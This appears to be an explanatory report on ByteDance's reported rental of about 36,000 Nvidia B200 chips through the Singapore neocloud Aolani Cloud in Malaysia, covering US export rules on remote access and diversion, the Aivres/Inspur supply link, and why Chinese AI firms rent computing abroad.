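# Malaysia as a Data-Center Host for Chinese AI Companies

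## Which chips, companies and rules are involved?

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore-based company, would buy the chips and run them there, and ByteDance would use them over a network, according to the summary in Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*.

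US export rules bar the sale of the B200 to China. At that time, according to the interpretation Nvidia gave the press, they did not bar a Chinese company from renting time on a B200 in another country. In November 2026 the US government began requiring a license for large rentals of this kind. It also cited a risk that chips sent to Malaysia could be sent on to China. That is a separate concern with separate evidence, though people often confuse the two.

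### The chip and the rack

The B200 is an Nvidia AI processor from the Blackwell generation. It is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a type of chip originally designed for drawing images. A large language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and this work splits into many small pieces that can be done at the same time. A GPU handles thousands of these pieces at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, attributes the importance of Nvidia's GPUs to this ability and adds that their high-bandwidth memory keeps them from sitting idle while waiting for data.

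AI companies need such chips for training and inference. In training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on a huge body of text. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a user sends it a question.

One chip is far too small to train a large model. In a comparison of its own products, Nvidia assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 3.6 terabytes. A Blackwell chip has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes 20 chips. Training needs considerably more memory to hold intermediate results, and 20 chips would take years to finish. Engineers therefore spread the job over thousands of chips. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The groups then exchange results so that every copy changes in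 the same way before the next step. Chips sit idle while they wait for this exchange, so the wiring between them is nearly as important as the chips themselves.

Nvidia's comparison assumes 32,768 chips working together. It is a projection from a sales page, not a record of a real training run, but it indicates the rough scale. The 36,000 chips in the ByteDance report are slightly more than that. An order of that size is enough to train a very large model, though the same chips could equally well run models for users.

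Nvidia (2026) sells Blackwell chips in several forms, including a server called the HGX B200 and a full cabinet called the GB200 NVL72. The liquid-cooled NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors so that software can treat them as what Nvidia calls "a single, massive GPU". According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but its network link outside the rack carries only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. Buyers therefore tend to count these systems in racks, and 36,000 chips make 500 racks. Engadget calls the B200 Nvidia's most powerful processor, which is slightly imprecise because Nvidia also lists a rack of newer Blackwell Ultra chips.

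### Who does what in a data center

One row of racks can involve up to four companies. The landlord owns the building and supplies electricity, cooling and network connections, and may never handle the chips. The server maker builds Nvidia's chips into working machines. A neocloud buys those machines, installs them in the landlord's building and rents out their use. Neoclouds mainly do this, unlike older cloud businesses such as Amazon's, which sell all kinds of computing. The customer pays for computing time, and its engineers log in from wherever they are, upload code and data, and download the results.

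One company can fill more than one of these roles. The biggest cloud companies, for example, often own their buildings and design their own servers. When different companies fill the roles, a phrase like "a Chinese data center in Malaysia" is ambiguous. It could mean a Chinese landlord with American tenants or a Chinese customer renting space from a Malaysian landlord, and US law treats those cases quite differently.

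In the March report, Aolani is the neocloud and ByteDance is its customer. Engadget reported in its headline that ByteDance was buying the chips, but in the article that Aolani was buying them and giving ByteDance access. The headline's mistake matters because much of the legal argument depends on who takes delivery.

### How US rules follow a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on commercial technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to ship a chip to Malaysia has to work through several questions under these rules in order.

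The first question is whether the EAR cover the chip. According to BIS's 2015 guidance for companies outside the United States, the EAR cover goods produced in the United States, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and foreign goods that derive directly from certain American technology or software. The last category matters most for AI chips. Nvidia is a Californian company, but it does not manufacture its own chips. Nvidia (2022) names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the maker of the H100, which is one generation older than the B200. Even if a chip goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center without entering the United States, the EAR still apply because it was made with American technology. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rewrote other parts of the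 regulations in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

An American item stays under the EAR "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold", according to BIS. Reexporting a covered item means sending it from one foreign country to another, for example from Malaysia to China. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end user or end use of an item within the same foreign country. A chip can therefore be "transferred" without being moved, if its owner starts using it for something else.

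BIS cannot inspect sites in Malaysia at will, but it can impose civil penalties on a foreign company that breaks the rules and deny it further American goods. A business that depends on renting out Nvidia chips would probably fear the loss of supply more than the penalties.

The exporter next classifies the chip. Every controlled item has a category number, and the advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The exporter then checks the category against the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, and BIS applies the same chip restrictions to Macau. Malaysia is not in D:5. Until November 2026, BIS did not in practice require a license for a B200 merely because the chip was going to Malaysia.

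Exporters may still need a license because of who the recipient is, even when the destination does not require one. Under the headquarters test, in force since November 2023, they need a license to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company itself is located. After exporters asked whether the test still applied, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese under the test, so ByteDance could not have avoided the license requirement by setting up a Malaysian company to buy B200s.

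The test depends on where the recipient and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on who their customers are. A neocloud headquartered in Singapore is not Chinese under this test even if most of its revenue comes from one Chinese client.

Finally, BIS names particular foreign companies, institutes and people on its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed party with an item subject to the EAR usually needs a license, even for ordinary commercial goods. Listed parties need not be Chinese, and the headquarters test can cover a Chinese company that isn't on the list.

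A license requirement still allows an export if BIS approves the exporter's application. But for many of these transactions BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve.

### How the rules measure a chip

The regulations need some way to tell an advanced chip from an ordinary one, and they mostly use a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

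TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers customarily count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the speed on a datasheet normally already includes the doubling. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip processes 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and multiplying each speed by the bit length puts them on a common scale. If the results differ, the higher one counts.

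The H100 makes a convenient example. Nvidia lists the main version at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure relies on sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in the tables and doubles the quoted speed. BIS counts only "dense" performance, without the technique, so the figure has to be halved:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

For 16-bit numbers Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations, again with sparsity. Half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is once more 15,832.

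The main control in 3A090 starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their silicon area. BIS also used TPP in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000, provided that their memory is also below a set speed and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 is well above the TPP limit.

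Under that policy, an application to ship H200s from the United States to a customer in Beijing gets a case-by-case review, but an application to ship them to the same customer's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. As an odd side effect, a Chinese company that wants to own American chips has a harder time getting a license if it goes abroad, though renting chips is treated differently.

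TPP can also be added up across chips. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for a data center's service to Chinese companies at a total TPP of 12,000,000, which is roughly 758 H100s.

### Remote access and diversion

With remote access, the chip stays in Malaysia and the neocloud still owns it. Only data crosses the border, with code and training text going in and perhaps a finished model coming out. Diversion means that the chip itself goes to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. For example, someone might declare that a shipment of servers is for a Malaysian data center and then send them on to China. Handing the servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a license would also be diversion, even if the servers stayed in Malaysia, because the headquarters test applies there too.

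Diverting a controlled chip violates the EAR, but for years BIS treated remote access differently. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. The regulations govern the movement of items, and a customer who rents computing time receives no item. Both opinions date from well before October 2022, when BIS began to restrict AI chips for China, so the officials who wrote them were not thinking about a Chinese company training a frontier model on tens of thousands of rented GPUs.

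The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption but does not completely abolish it. It requires a license to supply the chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data center serving Chinese companies on a large scale. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

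If the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train, there is an obvious case for treating rented chips like exported ones, because a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips in Beijing. But rented chips are easier to control. A neocloud can cut off a customer at any time, and a government can order it to, whereas a server that has reached China is effectively beyond their control. Cutting off a customer does not take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

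Renting chips and diverting them also leave different evidence. Rentals appear in contracts, invoices and usage logs, while diversion can be traced through shipping papers, serial numbers and machines missing from the data center. Proof that ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia is not evidence that anyone smuggles them out, and a smuggling case provides little evidence about the rental business. A jump in Malaysia's chip imports could reflect rentals, smuggling or a data center serving American customers.

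## What did ByteDance arrange with Aolani Cloud?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March 2026 that the roughly 36,000 chips amount to about 500 Blackwell computing systems, with a probable hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion. According to Tanna and Christy's Reuters summary the same day, ByteDance planned to use them for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from its customers worldwide. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* adds that Aolani buys the servers from Aivres, which assembles machines around Nvidia's chips.

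### Who confirmed what

The Journal attributed the size of the order to "people familiar with the matter", who could be employees of ByteDance, Aolani or a supplier, or people at a bank who had seen the papers. They were describing a plan, since The Standard gives the price on the condition that the plan goes through. The plan had apparently moved beyond discussion, because Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* mentions reports of initial payments, though it doesn't identify who paid whom.

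An Aolani spokesperson told Reuters that the company follows all the export control rules that apply to it and aims to serve multiple companies in Asia and elsewhere. Aolani told the Journal that its customers do not own the chips and have no claims over them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia, circumventing US export*. Its spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware at the time. The much larger figures for the new cluster all came from the unnamed people.

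Nvidia defended the practice but did not discuss the order. Its spokesperson said that the export rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. The spokesperson also told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives Nvidia products, directly or through a server maker. ByteDance did not immediately reply to Reuters.

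Tom's Hardware went further, writing in its headline and subheading that Nvidia had confirmed it had no objections and that BIS was "on board". The article quotes nobody from BIS. As the article explains, exports of these chips to Malaysia did not typically need a license, so BIS would have had no routine occasion to approve or refuse the deal. Nvidia and Aolani did not deny the report in their statements, which counts somewhat in its favor, but neither company confirmed the number of chips or named ByteDance as their user.

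The stated purposes are plausible. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder. It runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video creator Dreamina, and in January 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted five ByteDance products among the world's 50 most popular consumer AI apps. These apps need chips for inference, and foreign users get faster answers from chips outside China. However, "research outside China" only specifies where the work happens. It doesn't limit where ByteDance may use the resulting models, and none of the people quoted mentioned a contract term covering that use.

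### Do the figures fit together?

The figures of 500 systems and 36,000 chips are consistent if each system is an NVL72 rack, which holds 72 chips. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as GB200 NVL72 racks. The smaller HGX B200 server holds eight chips, so 500 of those would hold only 4,000. The match shows what kind of machine the Journal's sources meant, but it is weak evidence that the order exists, because one figure may have been calculated from the other.

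The price is rather high, at about $69,000 a chip ($2.5 billion divided by 36,000), or $5 million a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs by exploiting* puts the Indonesian telecom company Indosat's purchase of 32 GB200 racks at about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 a chip. At Indosat's price, 500 racks would cost about $1.6 billion.

Nobody has published a breakdown explaining the gap of more than $900 million. The larger figure may include more equipment around the racks. Connecting 500 racks takes switches and optical cables, and a cluster of that size also needs fast storage. A 32-rack installation needs much less of this equipment. Prices may also have changed after Indosat ordered its servers, which were in place by October 2025. The $2.5 billion looks like a rough estimate for a whole cluster, so $69,000 isn't a reliable price for a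 B200.

Electricity provides a better test, because a company has to secure it in advance and the amount limits how many chips it can run. Nvidia gives figures for a campus that another cloud company, Firmus, is building in Batam, Indonesia. It should grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 chips:

360,000 kW ÷ 170,000 chips ≈ 2.1 kW per chip

2.1 kW × 36,000 chips ≈ 76 MW

That per-chip figure is several times what a desktop computer uses because it includes a share of the power for everything else in the rack and probably some of the cooling. It is only approximate for Aolani's cluster, since Firmus may install different chips and "up to 170,000" is a maximum. But in September 2026, Aolani (2026) put its planned total at over 48,000 chips and more than 100 megawatts, which also works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

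Aolani committed to about 80 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity in* (2026). That would be enough for the 36,000-chip cluster in the Journal's report. If ByteDance took all 36,000 chips, about 4 megawatts would remain, enough to run fewer than 2,000 chips for other customers. The 80-megawatt commitment is the best evidence for the reported size that doesn't rely on unnamed sources, but it is circumstantial because a neocloud could fill that capacity with chips for any number of customers.

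### Aolani before the deal

The Decoder reports that a group of investors, including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. This structure is ordinary for a young company with investors from several countries, but it makes ownership harder to trace because Cayman companies do not have to publish shareholder lists. Ownership matters because the headquarters test depends on a company's ultimate parent. The Journal worked from company registry documents, and neither The Decoder nor Tom's Hardware names a Chinese parent in relaying its findings.

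Aolani is also a "Tier-1" Nvidia cloud partner. According to Tom's Hardware, such partners are certified by Nvidia and get priority access to its newest chips. This commercial status does not replace an export license where the law requires one.

ByteDance was already a customer of Aolani, which had been leasing it servers with H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025. The number of servers isn't in the coverage of the Journal's report, but the $100 million figure roughly limits how many there could be. At Indosat's price for newer chips, $100 million would buy about 2,300. H100s cost less, so Aolani may have had a few thousand chips in total when the Journal published its story. The new cluster would multiply Aolani's hardware by at least 25.

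Tom's Hardware infers that Aolani exists mainly to lease hardware to ByteDance, and that the H100 servers were probably a trial to see whether ByteDance could use such a cluster and whether US regulators would object. This is conjecture, but it is plausible, because a company with $100 million of equipment does not usually order $2.5 billion more unless it has a customer for it. According to the Journal's sources, Indosat also had a customer before it bought its racks. They say Aivres first found a Chinese startup, INF Tech, that wanted the computing power, and Indosat made the purchase once INF Tech had signed.

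It is not clear how Aolani would pay for its order, and Tom's Hardware raises the question without answering it. Aolani could have raised the money from investors, borrowed against a long rental contract, or asked ByteDance to pay a large part of the rent in advance. In the last case, ByteDance would in effect be financing machines that it is not allowed to buy, while Aolani took delivery and held title. Aolani says that customers have no claims over the chips, and paying in advance for a service does not by itself make the customer an owner.

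### Aivres and Inspur

Aivres, the supplier, is a California-based server maker connected to Inspur, a large Chinese server company that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2023. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, Inspur then renamed its California operation Aivres and kept the same offices and staff.

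Asia Times traces the change through filings by Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company. In its August 2023 interim report, the company called its wholly owned US distribution unit Aivres Systems. An earlier filing had called the unit Inspur Systems. In its next annual report, published in April 2024, the company no longer mentioned Aivres or any US operations. A columnist at the Chinese financial site Eastmoney wrote that Aivres had become a sister company of the listed firm instead of a subsidiary.

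BIS added six more Inspur units to the Entity List in March 2025, five in China and one in Taiwan, for contributing to supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. BIS did not add Aivres. In September 2025 it issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. Two months later the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33%, too small to trigger the rule.

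It is still uncertain who controls Aivres. Asia Times calls it Inspur's subsidiary, but a one-third stake would not normally make it one. Some Chinese commentators claim that the state-owned China Greatwall Technology Group now owns all of it, but they cite no official announcement. US law bars anyone from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a listed company, so Aivres could be breaking the law if it were buying for Inspur, however much of it Inspur owns. Four anonymous officials told the New York Times that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but did not make clear how far the inquiry had got.

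The New York Times found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced equipment to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. At the price in the ByteDance report, $3 billion is enough for about 43,000 chips. By the time the Journal reported on the Aolani plan, Aivres had apparently shipped more Blackwell hardware to the region than the whole plan required, which makes it more plausible that Aivres could fill such an order. The shipments may have included some of Aolani's first racks, but Asia Times does not identify the data centers that received them.

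Asia Times writes that the exported servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, while Eastern Mirror writes that they went to Southeast Asia and "were diverted to China". Eastern Mirror may have confused remote access with diversion. The Journal did report in November 2025 that some Aivres-built servers had reached China, but that is not evidence about Aolani's servers. In response to the investigation, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow the export rules.

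The connection is mainly a supply risk for Aolani. If BIS listed Aivres, Aivres could no longer buy Nvidia chips, and the Eastmoney columnist expected this to disrupt deliveries meant for ByteDance and Alibaba. Aolani could switch to another server maker, but this would probably cause some delay.

### Aolani's growth after March

Aolani spent the summer and autumn of 2026 announcing customers, partners and sites. It did not name ByteDance in any of these announcements.

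In August Aolani (2026) opened what it calls the Token Factory, a service for running AI models. Customers pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, rather than renting particular chips. The first models offered were DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, all from Chinese developers. Anyone can download these models, so offering them does not mean that Aolani is renting chips to their developers. Two weeks later Aolani (2026) announced that it would supply computing power to FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs models for other businesses. These announcements fit Aolani's claim that it wants many customers, but they do not show how its revenue is divided among them, because Aolani did not say how many chips either service uses.

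ByteDance's absence from the announcements is also weak evidence that it was not involved. Nscale, a British neocloud, gave ByteDance the use of over 2,000 B200 chips in Norway, and a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore provided 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue, but Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock market listing (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*).

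On 21 September, Aolani announced the largest agreement, a collaboration with Nvidia. Aolani expected to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000 chips.

Nvidia is also helping to pay for this expansion. Both companies call the arrangement a revenue-sharing and credit-support model. Nvidia argues that young AI companies have struggled to obtain computing power because lenders will not finance the chips even when the companies sign long contracts. Under the model, Nvidia earns its usual revenue from selling chips to a neocloud, then takes a share of the rental income from the chips it has supported. Nvidia does not set out the terms of the credit support. In such arrangements, a strong company usually promises to cover some of a weaker one's obligations, and lenders then offer the weaker company more money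 or a lower rate.

Nvidia now earns more when Aolani rents out more of the supported chips, and it may lose money if Aolani cannot pay its debts. Nvidia's staff also decide whether Aolani passes its compliance review. This is a moderate conflict of interest, since Nvidia already profited from every chip it sold to Aolani and has far more to lose from a breach of the export rules than it could earn from one neocloud. Neither company has said that the arrangement covers the cluster in the March report.

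A week later, Aolani's partner in the Philippines, YCO Cloud (2026), said it plans to open its site in the first quarter of 2027 with more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, for government bodies, local businesses and foreign AI companies. If these chips are part of the 22,000, as the dates and the chip model suggest, Malaysia's share is at most about 12,000.

On 19 October Aolani announced letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-center capacity at several sites in Malaysia, to begin operating in the second half of 2027. Xinhua reports that this would raise its planned capacity in the country from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580. At 2.1 kilowatts a chip, 500 megawatts could run about 236,000 chips, which would cost more than $16 billion at the March price. Seven months earlier the company had about $100 million of hardware. A letter of intent usually records what two parties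 hope to agree and seldom binds either to build or pay, so the expansion is best read as an ambition. Aolani said the capacity would serve AI companies and "global hyperscalers" (operators of the largest data-center fleets) but did not say which ones.

### How much of the cluster is running?

The September total does not fit neatly with the March report. If 22,000 new chips bring Aolani to just over 48,000, it must have counted about 26,000 others:

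48,000 − 22,000 = 26,000

The 26,000 chips presumably include the older H100s as well as any B200s, yet the Journal had reported 36,000 B200s alone. Aolani did not explain the difference of at least 10,000 chips, and neither have Nvidia or the news outlets that covered the announcement or the original deal.

One possible explanation is that ByteDance reduced its order. The Journal's sources may also have described a larger plan than the one the companies eventually signed, or Aolani may have counted only chips that it had installed or firmly ordered by September.

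Another possibility is that the March figure of 36,000 chips included some of those that Aolani announced as new in September. Up to 12,000 of the new chips are for Malaysia. If the other 26,000 are in Malaysia too, Aolani would have about 38,000 chips there in early 2027, which is close to the March figure. At 2.1 kilowatts each, they would need almost exactly the 80 megawatts that Aolani committed to in 2026. If the March figure did include new chips, up to a third of the cluster would be Blackwell Ultras, which the Journal's sources did not mention, and ByteDance would be using nearly everything Aolani has in the country. The numbers fit this explanation, but they depend on rounded figures and on guesses about where the chips are.

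The 26,000 chips are far more than the few thousand Aolani could have owned in March. Aolani either installed a great deal of hardware in six months or counted chips that were still on order. Its phrase "total deployment" could mean either, especially since the total includes chips that will not arrive until 2027.

Some Blackwell racks were in place by the summer. In July Rafay (2026), an American software company, announced that it and Aolani were deploying Nvidia's operating software on GB200 NVL72 systems, the type of rack in the ByteDance report. Rafay did not disclose the number of racks, their location or their users. It described tools for dividing an operator's machines among several customers. These would be less useful on a cluster reserved for ByteDance, though Aolani may want the same software on all its systems.

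As of early December 2026, there is no public figure for how many of the 36,000 chips Aolani has installed, and neither company has confirmed that ByteDance is using any of them. ByteDance's only publicly documented use of Aolani's hardware is the lease of H100 servers that began in February 2025. The number of undelivered racks has mattered more since 19 November, because Aolani's suppliers may now need a US license to ship them.

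## Why do Chinese AI firms rent computing abroad?

Chinese AI companies rent computing abroad to get chips, since they have plenty of buildings and electricity at home. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year, and a lot of the existing space is empty. ByteDance could house a cluster like Aolani's in China without much trouble, but it couldn't lawfully fill it with B200s, and the chips it can get there are weaker or scarce.

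### What Nvidia could sell to China

From late 2023, the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the US limits. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200, but its unusually fast memory makes it good at inference. During inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of an answer, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. Training depends much more on arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from spring 2026, estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Those chips have the combined arithmetic speed of only about 224,000 H100s.

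Exporters have since needed a license for the H20, and the US government has approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

In January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses for the much stronger H200. The exporter must show that the sale does not come at the expense of American buyers. The Chinese customer must adopt procedures for complying with the export rules, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). BIS also reportedly caps licenses at 75,000 chips per customer (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026), but no such cap applied to renting.

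Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips remained off limits to Chinese buyers. Nvidia tried to sell China a slower version, the B30A, but the US government blocked it in November 2025, according to The Decoder. A Chinese company that wanted Blackwell chips for a large cluster therefore had to rent them abroad or buy smuggled ones.

### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases from Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

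Beijing has an industrial motive as well as a security one. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose every order that goes to Nvidia.

In January 2026 China nonetheless approved the import of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, The Decoder reports. The United States would apparently allow the three companies only 225,000 in total, or 75,000 each. It is unclear how many of the chips arrived. ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its count because they were still unconfirmed and seemed to be in "regulatory limbo".

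Chinese AI firms that rent chips abroad don't need China's approval to import them, because the chips never enter the country. This gives firms a reason to rent even chip models that the U.S. and Chinese governments might both approve for sale.

### How good are Chinese chips?

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers have acquired about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. On paper, a 910B does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an Nvidia H100, and a 910C does about three quarters as much. It is uncertain whether the chips reach those speeds in practice and how good Huawei's software is.

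David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting thousands of chips into one system, and it says more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 systems are in operation. But this approach needs many chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

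Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and finds that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews. Epoch AI blames a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the chips need as well as processors. Huawei has said that it outsells Nvidia in China. That may well be true, but Nvidia can hardly sell there, so Huawei's lead is weak evidence that Chinese companies have enough chips.

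Huawei may be catching up faster than some American analysts assumed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei said that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The original release date matches the institute's forecast, which suggests that the institute had this chip in mind. Even so, the H200 is a generation behind the B200, and an earlier launch does not ease the memory shortage.

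The other Chinese chipmakers are much smaller. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, with the combined computing power of only 70,500 H100s. Analysts think ByteDance's growing budget could benefit several second-tier companies, above all Iluvatar CoreX (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*). By mid-2025 Iluvatar had shipped about 53,000 chips, equivalent to 9,600 H100s. A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 36,000 B200s would be equivalent to 90,000 H100s, more than nine times the computing power of everything Iluvatar had shipped.

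### What do the rented chips do?

Some Chinese firms rent computing abroad to train new models. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest large language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent's executives have said that the company will use its new computing capacity first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to run them, and that its cloud business might later rent some of it out (Dina, 2026, *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*).

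Chinese AI firms also rent computing abroad to run models for foreign customers, which they would do even without export controls. If the United States allowed B200 sales to China, ByteDance would probably move some of its training back to China but keep serving many of its foreign users from chips abroad.

Chinese AI companies also rent computing to run recommendation systems, which choose the next video for each TikTok user or the products an online shop displays. These systems need AI chips, but their models are not the chatbots and video generators that US officials worry about most. The US rule of November 2026 exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media if they meet certain conditions, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. US officials evidently thought such work was common enough on rented chips to deserve an exemption.

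No Chinese company has published how it divides its rented chips among these uses. The Tencent statement lists the company's priorities in order but gives no percentages. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Any breakdown might soon be out of date, because a customer can train a model on a cluster for two months and then use the same chips to run it for users.

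ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies do much large-scale training abroad. It argues that latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance, probably prevents this. A reader commented that latency should not matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about latency. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but they are all in the same data center, and an engineer checking on the run from Beijing can easily tolerate a delay of a fraction of a second. Latency would be a serious problem only if a company split one training run between China and Malaysia.

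### How data and models cross the border

The training data has to reach the foreign site, and the finished model may have to come back. For a language model neither is difficult. Take the model with 1.8 trillion parameters from Nvidia's comparison, which occupies 3.6 terabytes, and a leased line that carries 10 gigabits a second:

3.6 terabytes × 8 = 28.8 terabits

28,800 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 2,880 seconds, or 48 minutes

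A training text of 15 trillion tokens takes up perhaps 60 terabytes, which the same line could carry in about 13 hours. Training runs last weeks or months, so this is a minor delay. Video takes much longer to send, because a video model may need several petabytes, and each petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take more than nine days.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded the data on them onto rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the finished model home. The report covers only one company, and there is no good evidence of how common this method is.

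Chinese law restricts the export of personal data, which limits what companies can train on abroad. Public web text raises few difficulties, but the chatbot conversations of hundreds of millions of Chinese users are far more sensitive. A company might therefore train a model abroad on general text, then bring it back to China and refine it there on its users' data. Refining usually takes much less computing than the original training, so weaker chips in China may be enough.

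### Cases outside Malaysia

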